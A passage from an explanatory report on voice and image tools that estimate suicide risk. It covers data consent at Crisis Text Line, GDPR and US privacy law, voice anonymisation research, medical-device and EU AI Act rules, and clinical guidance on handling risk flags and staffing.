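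Crisis Text Line linked to its terms at the start of each conversation, but they ran to 50 paragraphs, according to The Waltonian's *The Crisis Text Line Responds to Scrutiny Over Sharing Data*. A founding board member, danah boyd, acknowledged that nobody in crisis reads such terms and that accepting them is not consent. *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022) explains that the charity made the data-sharing deal with Loris because the company might teach useful skills to more people and bring in money for the crisis service. The charity kept a significant share in Loris. With hindsight, boyd would have voted against the deal.

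boyd still defends some uses without explicit consent. When too many people text at once, software analyses their first messages and moves those at greatest physical risk up the queue. Earlier conversations help to improve that software and to train counsellors. The case for sorting the queue is much stronger than the case for Loris, because it helps the texter get care, and asking permission first could delay an urgent reply. But boyd also admits that the signals can be biased, so the service still has to check whom the software moves down the queue.

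Crisis Text Line has since made its policy easier to understand. In *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”*, its chief executive, Trujillo (2025), writes that the charity made no money from its relationship with Loris and required Loris to return or delete the data. Texters now get a link to a policy that starts with a plain summary, and they can text DELETE to have their data erased. But to use the service, they must still accept the policy, which includes research on anonymised conversations. A separate question about research, asked after the conversation, would let them refuse it and still use the service.

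Neither the 2022 announcement nor Trujillo's letter mentions deleting software that Loris had built from the conversations. Anyone who shares recordings with a developer should settle in the contract whether software built from them must also be deleted, because deleting the recordings does not change a model already trained on them.

### Applying the GDPR

A service that wants to use a voice or image tool should first work out what kind of data it holds. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a recording that can be linked to a person is personal data. A suicide risk score is also health data, which gets extra protection. Voice and face measurements count as specially protected biometric data only if the service processes them to identify someone. Measuring jitter to estimate risk may not meet that test, while using a voiceprint to recognise repeat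 callers would. The distinction makes little practical difference to a suicide risk tool, because its health data needs the extra protection anyway.

The service needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and, for health data, an exception under Article 9. A clinic may be able to rely on the healthcare exception if its staff are bound by professional secrecy. Model training is a different purpose and needs its own justification, such as explicit consent or a research exception in national or EU law. Consent must be specific, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. A school or employer will struggle to show that consent was freely given, because pupils and staff may fear the consequences of refusing.

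Article 9 also has an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves. It is a doubtful basis for scoring posted pictures, because someone who posts a dark photograph has not made public that they are suicidal. The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, though individual countries can. It still protects living people who appear in a dead person's pictures.

The "vital interests" exception allows health data to be used without consent to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It could allow a hotline to give an ambulance crew the details of a caller who has lost consciousness. It would not justify scoring thousands of people in case one is in danger, or keeping their recordings to train a model.

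The service will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment before it starts, because Article 35 requires one when processing is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and set out the risks and protections. For the student tool discussed earlier, it should include the roughly 2,050 false alarms expected per 10,000 students and explain why asking students directly would not be enough. If the risk is still high with the protections in place, the service must consult the data protection authority.

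Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Automatically sending the police to someone's home would probably count. If the decision uses health data, the service needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The restriction still applies if a person approves every flag without reviewing it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. The EU AI Act has separate rules on human oversight.

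People can also ask a service to delete their data, for example after they withdraw consent. There are exceptions, including for research that deletion would seriously impair. It is less clear what must happen to a model already trained on the data. If someone could extract personal data from the model, deleting the recordings alone may not be enough. A developer should list the recordings used to train each version, so that it can leave out withdrawn ones when it next trains the model. The consent form should say how long that will take.

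### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Some of these rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *European Union’s Digital Omnibus Package, Part II* (2025), the package would relax the limits on automated decisions and give organisations 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach.

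EU member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. That definition could have left some coded voice recordings outside the law's scope. The member states also want to allow AI to be trained on sensitive data, with new safeguards.

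The campaign group noyb objects to another part of the text, a new Article 88bis. It argues in *AI* that the article would treat almost any use of personal data for AI as a "legitimate interest", so companies would not need to ask for consent. That would be a large change for ordinary data, but the wording on sensitive data matters more for suicide risk tools, because a legitimate interest does not by itself permit the use of health data.

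These proposals are not law yet. The European Parliament had not agreed its position when White's article appeared on 22 October, and Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* attributes a pause in Parliament's talks to a split within its largest political group. Anyone building a tool now should follow the existing GDPR and avoid a design that would be legal only if the proposals pass.

### Privacy law in the United States

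The United States has no single equivalent of the GDPR, so protection depends largely on who holds the recording. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It would normally cover a voice tool in a hospital, but usually not the same tool in an app that people download themselves, or a social media company that scans pictures. A free crisis line that does not bill insurers may also fall outside HIPAA. A separate education law covers most school records.

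HIPAA lets a hospital use a recording for treatment without separate permission. Using it for research usually requires the patient's signed authorisation unless a review board waives it. But HIPAA no longer applies once the hospital has de-identified the data, either by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including voiceprints and full-face photographs, or by having an expert confirm that the risk of identification is very small. A transcript can meet these standards more easily than a recording, so it may end up with less legal protection.

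Outside HIPAA, the main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that mislead consumers or treat them unfairly. Three of its cases are especially relevant:

- In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models built with users' pictures, as well as the pictures of users who had closed their accounts.
- In 2023 it ordered the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing health data with advertisers after promising to keep it private.
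- Also in 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million in a case about its Alexa assistant, which had kept children's voice recordings for too long and failed to honour some parents' deletion requests.

The FTC has much less power over genuine non-profits, so a non-profit that runs a hotline may face less federal scrutiny than a company doing the same work. The FTC still has authority over the non-profit's commercial partners. According to Reierson, a member of the Federal Communications Commission asked the FTC in 2022 to investigate Crisis Text Line's consent practices.

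Some states go further. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private organisations to publish a deletion schedule and to get written permission before they collect a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, though a 2024 amendment stops them from claiming again each time an organisation repeats the same scan. The law exempts information captured from patients in a healthcare setting. Whether it covers a tool that measures pitch and jitter without identifying the speaker is less clear. An organisation that uses a tool to map points on a face is at greater risk of a lawsuit.

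Illinois also passed a law on AI in therapy in 2025. If licensed professionals record a session and use AI to assist their work, the client must first agree in writing to that specific use. Accepting general terms does not count. The law bars these professionals from letting AI detect emotions or mental states. A suicide risk score from a client's voice could well fall under that ban, so a therapist in Illinois should get legal advice before using such a tool.

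Washington's My Health My Data Act, written for companies outside HIPAA, may be the best fit for voice and image tools. It covers health information that an algorithm infers from other data, so a risk score based on holiday pictures would count. It also covers voice recordings from which software could extract an identifying template. A company needs consent to collect such data, unless the data is necessary for a service the person asked for. It needs separate consent to share the data and a signed authorisation to sell it. People can ask a company to delete their data and can sue under the state's consumer protection law. The act has no general exemption for non-profits.

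An app offered nationwide could apply the Washington and Illinois consent rules everywhere, which would be simpler than running a different system in each state. States often revise these laws, so the developer's lawyers should check the current text before launch.

### Changing the voice before analysis

Speaker anonymisation alters a recording so that the voice no longer identifies the speaker, but it might also remove the signs of risk that a model needs. In *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection*, Cui, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested how much this would reduce accuracy. They used self-descriptions from the same 1,223 Chinese adolescents as in the study that trained one model on ten speaking tasks.

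The researchers compared eight methods. Two used simple signal processing to shift the pitch or the formants. Four used neural networks to convert the recording into another person's voice. The last two transcribed the recording and had a synthetic voice read out the text, which discards the original sound. For each method, the researchers fine-tuned the speech language model Qwen2.5-Omni on the altered recordings, using 80% of the adolescents for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. They repeated this three times and averaged the results.

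The researchers measured privacy using software that compares two recordings to determine whether the same person is speaking. It can wrongly match two different people or fail to match two recordings of the same person. Making the software stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where both errors are equally common. A rate of 0 means perfect recognition, and 0.5 means the software does no better than guessing.

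| Recording | Accuracy in detecting risk | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 0.702 | 0.185 |
| Best voice conversion (RVC) | 0.680 | 0.510 |
| Best synthetic reading (CosyVoice) | 0.658 | 0.497 |
| RVC and CosyVoice combined | 0.692 | Not reported |

With the original recordings, the software wrongly matched 18.5% of pairs from different people and missed 18.5% of pairs from the same person. After voice conversion, it did no better than guessing. Voice conversion kept much of the original rise and fall in pitch, while the synthetic reading kept the words more faithfully. Averaging the predictions from these two versions brought accuracy to within one percentage point of that with the original recordings. The other six methods clearly reduced accuracy.

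The test group had only about 122 adolescents. The model classified roughly 86 of them correctly with original speech, 83 after voice conversion and 84 with the combination. The researchers found no statistically clear difference between the original and the combination (p = 0.677), but a test on so few people could easily have missed a real loss of several points. Even the 4.4-point drop for the synthetic reading was not statistically clear (p = 0.136). The study shows that a model can still work after anonymisation, but it doesn't establish that accuracy falls by only one point. The original accuracy was also modest, since labelling everyone "at risk" would have been right about 53% of the time.

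A high equal error rate does not guarantee privacy either. Raising boys' voices and lowering girls' voices by four semitones gave a rate of 0.512, slightly higher than the rate for the best voice conversion. But anyone who knew the method could shift the voices back. Neural conversion is harder to reverse, though an attacker could train recognition software on converted voices. The study does not report testing this. Shifting the formants protected speakers least, with a rate of 0.295.

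Reducing background noise before voice conversion made the original speakers easier to recognise, lowering the equal error rate from 0.185 to 0.155. It also reduced the accuracy of the best voice conversion from 0.680 to 0.664. Developers should therefore test all the steps together, because a step that improves the sound can harm both privacy and accuracy.

Changing a voice does not hide what the person says. A girl who mentions her village, her twin brother and her father's accident may be easy to identify in any voice. The synthetic reading repeats her words almost exactly, so it protects her less than you would expect from its equal error rate.

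In the SpeechWellness Challenge, for example, the organisers disguised the adolescents' voices, but outside companies still received what the adolescents had said. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models*, transcribed the answers, including those about extreme distress, and used two commercial language models, GPT-4o and Qwen-Plus, to summarise them. They also tried OpenAI's transcription service. A data-sharing agreement should state which outside services researchers may use, and someone should remove names, places and unusual details from transcripts before researchers send them to those services.

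### Keeping recordings close and for less time

The best way to protect recordings is to avoid collecting them in one place. With on-device processing, a phone computes the score and sends only the result, or a small set of acoustic features. The recording never leaves the phone, so a breach of the service's servers can't expose it. Simple models run easily on a phone, but large speech language models may need a more powerful computer. A hospital or hotline can run these on its own machines, much as Lebanon's helpline transcribed its calls on site.

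On-device processing has limits. Detailed voice features can still identify a speaker, and some can be turned back into rough speech, so the phone should send as few as possible. Someone who shares the phone, such as a violent partner, might see the app or its result. Because the service doesn't receive the recording, it is also harder to check a flag or find out why the tool makes more mistakes with some accents. One compromise is to let the user choose whether to send a short clip to the counsellor who reviews the flag.

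If a service does store recordings, it should decide in advance when to delete them. If a hotline records 200 calls a day and keeps them for two years, a thief could steal about 146,000 recordings. Deleting them after 30 days would limit that to 6,000. Staff may need to keep a few for longer, for example after a complaint or a death, but they should write down the reason for each. Backups and copies held by contractors need the same deadline.

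Deleting everything quickly makes it harder to test a tool against later outcomes. A study that follows people for a year needs to keep some data for at least that long. It can store the scores and a few features under a code, hold the key separately, and keep full recordings only from people who agreed. The service should keep these research files apart from its care records, so that researchers can't look up callers and counsellors don't come across old research scores.

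Access logs record who opened a recording, when and why. They work only if each staff member has their own account and someone checks the logs for signs of misuse, such as a person downloading hundreds of files or opening a neighbour's record. Logs can't prevent the first misuse, so the service also needs encryption and tight limits on who can listen. Requiring a login for each link would have limited the leak of students' screenshots in Vancouver.

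A buyer can test these protections before signing a contract by sending the vendor a recording made by an actor and asking for its deletion. The buyer can then ask for evidence that the file has been removed from the servers and backups and was not used to train the next version of the model. A vendor that can't provide this evidence is unlikely to manage the same for a real caller's recording.

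## Finding out which medical-device and AI rules apply

A service can handle its recordings well and still buy a tool that was sold illegally. Medical-device law and the EU's AI Act set their own conditions, and which conditions apply depends largely on what the maker says the tool is for.

### One score, three descriptions

A company with a model that turns 20 seconds of speech into a score could sell that score as wellness information, decision support or a diagnostic aid without changing the model.

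| Description of the score | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| "Notice when you sound stressed" | Probably free of device rules | Probably not a medical device, but the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition apply |
| "Helps clinicians decide whom to assess for suicide risk" | Device, because the software analyses sound | Medical device that needs an outside assessment |
| "Detects suicidal ideation" | Device | Medical device that needs an outside assessment |

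Real descriptions are often vaguer. In a June press release, Canary Speech (2026) announced that Canary Ambient was available in Zoom's app marketplace, "Putting Real-Time Vocal Biomarker Insights Into Every Telehealth Visit". "Insights" could mean general information about someone's mood, but "biomarker" and "telehealth visit" suggest that a clinician will use the result in a patient's care. The headline mentions neither an illness nor suicide, so it is unclear which description fits. A buyer should ask for the written statement of intended use and check that the sales staff don't promise more than it does.

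Careful wording may not convince a regulator. In July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness wearables, about its "Blood Pressure Insights" feature. According to the National Law Review, the FDA objected that WHOOP had no authorisation for the feature, citing its daily blood pressure estimates and the phrase "medical grade".

### When the FDA treats software as a device

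Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. A tool for detecting suicidal ideation fits that description. Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but only if it meets all four conditions explained in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or a sensor system.
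- It works with medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as symptoms and test results.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
- The professional can check the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A voice score fails the first condition. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses the sound of people coughing or reciting certain sentences to diagnose bronchitis or a sinus infection. The student tool that Lyu and colleagues tested also analyses recited sentences. Face video and posted photographs fail too, because the FDA counts any picture as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, even a picture taken for another reason.

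A tool that reads only transcripts has a better chance of meeting the first condition, although the guidance does not discuss transcripts of conversations. It could still fail the others if it deals with emergencies. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from ordinary medical information, but the rules apply in full if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that people rely more on software when they have no time to check it, so it would probably treat an alert about imminent suicide risk the same way.

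The exemption is also limited to software for licensed, registered or certified health professionals, which many crisis-line volunteers and some school counsellors are not. The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions come from an act of Congress.

If a similar device is already on the market, the maker of a new one can usually apply for clearance to sell it by showing that the two are equivalent. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through a route called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full approval.

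### What the wellness policy allows

Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is not a medical device, according to the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026). The FDA generally chooses not to enforce device rules for other low-risk wellness products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes the 2026 policy as somewhat broader than the previous one, with new conditions for wearables that estimate certain body measurements.

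An app that tells users they sound tense and suggests a breathing exercise could qualify as a wellness product, because stress management counts as a wellness purpose, but an app that tells users they sound suicidal could not. An app that shows users a "stress" score but alerts a counsellor when the score is very high is harder to classify. If the maker intends the alert to find people at risk of suicide, that function has a medical purpose, even if users see only a stress score.

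The FDA does not check the accuracy of wellness products before they go on sale, so a wellness label is not a sign of quality.

### Authorised tools and the end of Kintsugi

There seems to be no announcement that the FDA has authorised a voice or face tool to detect suicide risk. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence than a search of the FDA's records, so a buyer should ask the vendor for an authorisation number and look it up in the agency's public databases. The entry states what the device is for, and an authorisation for depression would not cover suicide risk. A vendor's claim to be "FDA registered" does not show that its product is authorised, because companies can register with the agency without any product authorisation.

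The Californian startup Kintsugi tried to get a voice tool for depression through the FDA's De Novo route. Its slides on the FDA's website describe software that analysed 20 seconds of speech for signs of depression and anxiety, and a study that compared the software's results with a structured clinical interview. Hart (2026), in *It’s not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, reports that the company ran out of money before it obtained clearance. Its founder, Grace Chang, told Hart that explaining AI to the regulator had taken a long time, and government shutdowns caused further delay. Hart does not report that the FDA refused the application, so the lack of clearance is not evidence that the tool was inaccurate.

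The company announced its closure on 11 February 2026, according to AI Directory (2026). In the closing statement, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang writes that the company "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance". A buyer could easily misread this to mean that the FDA had cleared the product.

Kintsugi released most of its technology as open source, but the FDA has not authorised it. A developer who wanted to use it to detect suicide risk would need new labels, new tests and a new application to the FDA. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open-source releases often lack the training and testing records that regulators expect.

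The release could also let employers or insurers score people's voices without clinical safeguards. Chang told Hart that the organisations with the most to gain from misusing the technology face the highest barriers to using it, and that underuse is the more realistic risk. But those barriers are mostly legal and differ between countries. An employer faces a much clearer ban in the EU than in the United States.

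### Device classes in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for the diagnosis, prevention, prediction or treatment of disease, but not software for general well-being. It sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could seriously damage someone's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

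A missed case can end in death, so there is a good argument for putting a suicide risk tool in class III. A maker might argue for a lower class because a clinician assesses every patient whatever the score. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device before the maker can apply the CE mark and sell it. A buyer should ask for the notified body's certificate and check that the intended purpose includes suicide risk. Hospitals that build a tool only for their own patients can sometimes avoid the notified body's assessment, but they still have to meet safety requirements and justify not using a product already on the market.

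### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission interprets the act to mean that measurements of a voice or face can count as biometric data even if nobody uses them to identify the person. The definition excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness. A tool that analyzes only transcripts, or scores photographs of landscapes, is not an emotion recognition system because it does not use biometric data.

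The EU AI Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk, which brings extra duties. AI medical devices that must be assessed by a notified body are also high-risk, as is software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending help. A crisis line's software could therefore be high-risk even if it analyses only transcripts.

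Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, test accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them. They must also complete a formal assessment before selling them. Organisations that use the systems must follow the instructions and assign trained staff to oversee them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties. This law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is separate from the GDPR proposals still under negotiation. These are the dates that matter most for voice and face tools:

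| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition and emergency calls | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

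A voice tool for suicide risk could count as both an emotion recognition system and a medical device. The 2026 law clarifies that its maker should follow the assessment procedure for medical devices, but the rules for the two categories start on different dates. A cautious developer would plan for December 2027.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same design without the new duties until it makes a significant change to that design. This gives makers a reason to sell early and then avoid changing the model, although voice models often need retraining for new phones, languages or age groups.

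Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a narrower definition of "safety component", which could take some AI features inside larger products out of the high-risk category. This change makes little difference to a standalone voice tool, because software that is itself a medical device can be high-risk without being a safety component. Makers and users of AI are also now allowed to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, which could help fill the gap in evidence on unequal errors between groups.

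The rules for devices may change again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying medical-device law (European Parliament, 2025). Devices would no longer have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission specifically reimposed them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Parliament's health committee has kept most of the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), but it is not yet law.

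### Whether a school could screen pupils' voices

Suppose a secondary school in the EU wants every pupil to read a few sentences into a tablet so that software can flag those who may be having suicidal thoughts. A counsellor would then speak to each flagged pupil.

The school first has to decide whether the software infers emotions. It should assume that the ban applies unless it can rely on an exception. Much of what these models detect is probably low mood, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines give a tool for detecting burnout or depression at work or in schools as an example of a banned system. The vendor could argue that suicidal ideation is a health condition. It could also argue that the ban mentions only emotions, while the act's definition of emotion recognition covers both emotions and intentions.

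A wellness product can't rely on the medical exception, because the Commission reads the exception as covering certified medical devices, not tools that monitor general well-being. If the vendor tried to avoid device law this way, the product would therefore be illegal in the school.

The case for allowing a certified suicide-risk device would be stronger. The vendor could also rely on the safety exception, which the Commission accepts for protecting life and health. But the school would have to show that scanning every pupil was necessary and proportionate, even though it could ask pupils directly instead. About four in five flags from a tool like the one Lyu and colleagues tested would be wrong, so the screening would probably be unlawful even with a certified device. A court could disagree, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

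A school doctor who used a certified device with one pupil already in care would face much less legal risk. Researchers may be able to record pupils for a study, because the act exempts AI built solely for scientific research, but they could not turn the study into a routine screening service without meeting the full rules. Privacy law would apply in every case.

The United States has no equivalent federal ban. The same screen would be a medical device there, so the vendor would need FDA authorisation before selling it for this purpose. State laws could add limits.

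The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban. In Great Britain, software with a medical purpose must meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. Even a legal device could be hard to justify in the health service, because the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidelines for the NHS, advises staff not to use risk assessment tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm.

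## Putting the tool under clinical supervision

Clinical supervision means trained staff review a tool's flags, decide how to respond and are accountable for their decisions. A service that buys a lawful tool must still decide how staff may use the scores, and guidelines in England and the United States differ sharply on this.

### What guidelines say about risk scores

NICE's 2022 *Self-harm* guideline advises staff not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. It also rules out sorting patients into low, medium and high risk for those purposes. Instead, a mental health professional should assess what each person needs and how to keep them safe.

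NICE wrote these rules for people who have self-harmed. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (April 2025) applies them to every mental health practitioner in England and tells services to remove risk categories from their record systems. It points out that staff had rated four in five UK mental health patients who died by suicide as "low" or "no" risk at their last contact, so a low rating should not reassure anyone.

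A voice tool that displays "low", "medium" or "high" risk beside a patient's name would go against this guidance in an English mental health service, however accurate it was. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a tool that only reminds a clinician to ask about current suicidal thoughts, since it is not used to predict a later attempt or to decide who gets care.

US hospitals must meet the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, to keep the commission's accreditation. Staff must use a validated tool to screen every patient aged 12 or over whose main reason for care is a behavioural health condition. Anyone who screens positive must be assessed with direct questions about suicidal ideation, plans, intent and past behaviour. Staff must then record the patient's overall level of risk, a practice NHS England wants services to stop. A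 voice score could not replace this assessment, which requires direct questions.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, found too little evidence to judge whether screening for suicide risk does more good than harm in adults without signs or symptoms (*Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults*, 2026). It reached the same conclusion for younger people in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents*. This is not advice against screening, and it doesn't contradict the Joint Commission's rule, which covers people already in mental health care. But a university that scored every student's voice would mostly be screening people with no known problem, for whom even direct questions have no proven benefit.

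### Care that does not depend on a score

Spittal and colleagues recommend that staff do three things for everyone treated in hospital for self-harm: assess the person's needs and respond to them, treat changeable risk factors such as substance use or low mood, and offer aftercare that has worked in trials.

In a comparison with 12 principles for a good screening programme, health-record models met one, because researchers understand how common suicide and self-harm are and whom they affect. The models partly met another, which requires an agreed response to a positive result. They did not meet the other ten, which include having the staff and services for timely care and showing that benefits outweigh harms. Voice tools have far less evidence behind them and would be unlikely to do better.

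Marie, Berrouiguet and colleagues (2026) describe VigilanS, a French aftercare programme, in *Clinical predictors of suicide reattempts in the VigilanS follow-up program*. Staff phone patients for six months after they leave hospital following a suicide attempt, and monitor those at high risk for another six.

The evidence for aftercare is encouraging but mixed. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* lists three randomised trials in which people who received a brief intervention were less likely to attempt suicide. In *Group-Based Suicide Safety Planning and Skills Training for Veterans*, 22% of veterans offered the group programme attempted suicide, had an interrupted or abandoned attempt, or died by suicide, compared with 27% of those in usual care. That difference could easily be due to chance. For actual attempts alone, the figures were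 15% and 26%, but the researchers added that analysis afterwards. A hospital can at least offer such programmes to every suitable patient without first deciding who is at high risk.

### The case for a score as a second prompt

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, dispute NICE's position, noting that its evidence review included only two studies. Both compared how well different professionals predicted repeat self-harm, and neither tested what happens to patients when staff use a tool. The committee relied mainly on its own experience, including for its worry that services would use low scores to deny care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel consider that worry valid, but nobody has tested whether tools lead to more denial of care than clinicians' unaided judgement does. They also criticise NHS England for extending the rules to other patients without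 a new review.

The article declares that Fazel helped develop several suicide risk models. Its criticism of NICE's process is still fair, but it isn't an argument for using any particular tool. Seyedsalehi and Fazel oppose putting tools into practice before researchers have validated them and studied their effects. They also wanted NICE to consider evidence on predictive accuracy. The review by Spittal and colleagues has since summarised much of that evidence, and the results are discouraging.

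A more modest use of a score is to prompt a second question. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes this use in the mental health clinics of three US health systems. Patients normally fill in a depression questionnaire with one question about thoughts of death or self-harm. If they skip that question or answer "no", the assessment may end there. In the trial, a health-record model can flag such a patient, and the clinician then goes on to the Columbia scale as if the answer had been "yes". The model plays no part in later treatment decisions.

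This is the best fit for a voice tool, because people who deny suicidal thoughts are the ones it is supposed to help. NHS England also tells practitioners not to take a denial at face value. Used this way, a flag changes very little:

| | No flag | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Person reports suicidal thoughts | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Person denies them or skips the question, but staff are concerned | Full assessment | Full assessment |
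| Person denies them or skips the question, and staff have no other concern | Usual care | A fuller conversation about suicide |

A low score must never cancel or shorten care, and staff should keep asking everyone the questions they asked before.

### Responding to a flag

There seems to be no guideline on how to respond to a flag from a voice tool. The procedure below adapts general guidance on suicide assessment to a crisis line that scores calls and a clinic that scores appointments.

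The flag should go to the person already talking to the caller or patient, and to the supervisor on shift. Reception staff, relatives, employers and police should not receive it. It should be a plain reminder, such as "Consider asking about suicide", with no number or colour. The screen should show nothing for people not flagged.

Staff should respond to a flag before the call or appointment ends. If the score arrives later, a clinician should review it and contact the person the same day. NICE gives GPs 48 hours to provide initial aftercare to patients they have assessed after self-harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Self-harm* (2022). Two days would be too long after a flag because, unlike those patients, the person may not yet have spoken to a professional about suicide.

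NHS England suggests opening the subject by saying that many people have thoughts of ending their lives, then asking whether this person has. It recommends open questions, such as "What is on your mind at the moment about suicide?" It advises against "Can you keep yourself safe?", which puts too much responsibility on someone in distress. The counsellor then asks about intent, plans, earlier attempts and what has kept the person safe so far. If the person asks why the subject came up, the counsellor should say truthfully that software prompted the question and that the software is often wrong.

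The counsellor and the person then work out what raises or lowers the risk. NHS England gives the example of Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed. He is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he drinks, has migraines or feels like a burden. His brother, exercise and hopes for a new business make him safer. A voice score contains none of this information, which staff need to help him make a useful plan.

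A safety plan is a short written list that the person makes with the counsellor and keeps. NHS England's example, by Stanley and Brown, has six steps:

- signs that a crisis may be starting, such as an anniversary or growing hopelessness
- things the person can do alone that have helped before
- people, places and activities that offer distraction
- people to ask for support, and what to do if they are not available
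- crisis lines and professionals, and what the person wants from them
- ways to make the person's surroundings safer

On a crisis line, the counsellor can read the plan back and send a copy if the caller says that is safe. In a clinic, the patient and clinician can review it at the next appointment.

Any staff member should be able to call an ambulance when someone's life is in immediate danger. Otherwise, only a named senior clinician should decide whether to contact relatives or police without the person's agreement, because police visits and detention can do serious harm. That decision must rest on something the person has said or done, or on information from someone who knows them, never on the tool's flag alone. If a flagged caller hangs up without mentioning suicide, staff can phone back if the caller agreed to this at the start, but they should not trace the call.

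The service should keep two records. The care record describes the conversation, the plan and the reasons for each decision. A separate log holds the time of the flag, the software version, who saw the flag and when, and what they did. Keeping scores out of the care record prevents a later clinician from mistaking an old flag for a diagnosis. A US hospital still has to record a level of risk, but it should base that level on the clinical assessment.

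The tool should score recordings only when someone is available to respond to a flag. A crisis line with counsellors on shift can use it all night if a senior clinician is on call. A clinic whose app records people at home must either pay for night cover or turn off scoring when it closes. The app should show crisis line numbers to every user, whatever their score.

Some people will not answer when staff call. *Suicide risk and REDCap* describes two US studies, one of sailors and one of veterans, in which answers above a set threshold triggered an alert and licensed mental health staff made contact. The researchers counted how many attempts it took to reach people and how many people they never reached. A service that uses a voice tool needs to track both numbers and have a rule for when to stop trying.

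### How many staff it takes

In a group of 10,000 students, the student voice tool would flag about 2,540, of whom about 490 would have suicidal ideation. If each flag led to a 45-minute conversation, one round of screening would take about 1,900 hours of counselling, including about 1,540 hours with students who don't have suicidal ideation. The total comes to nearly four hours for each student correctly flagged.

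Suppose the university has four counsellors, each with 25 hours a week for appointments. They would need 19 weeks to see every flagged student, even if they saw nobody else. NHS England notes that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, so many of these appointments would come far too late. The university would need about 76 counsellors to see all the flagged students within a week.

Recording 500 students a week, instead of all 10,000 at once, would produce about 127 flags and 95 hours of work each week. That would still take up nearly all of the four counsellors' time, including the time they now give to students who ask for help. The higher threshold, which produces about 700 flags, would reduce the total to about 525 hours, but the tool would find only about 230 students. Starting with a 10-minute conversation would take about 420 hours, plus a full assessment for anyone who discloses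 suicidal thoughts. But students who hid their thoughts on a questionnaire may also hide them from a stranger.

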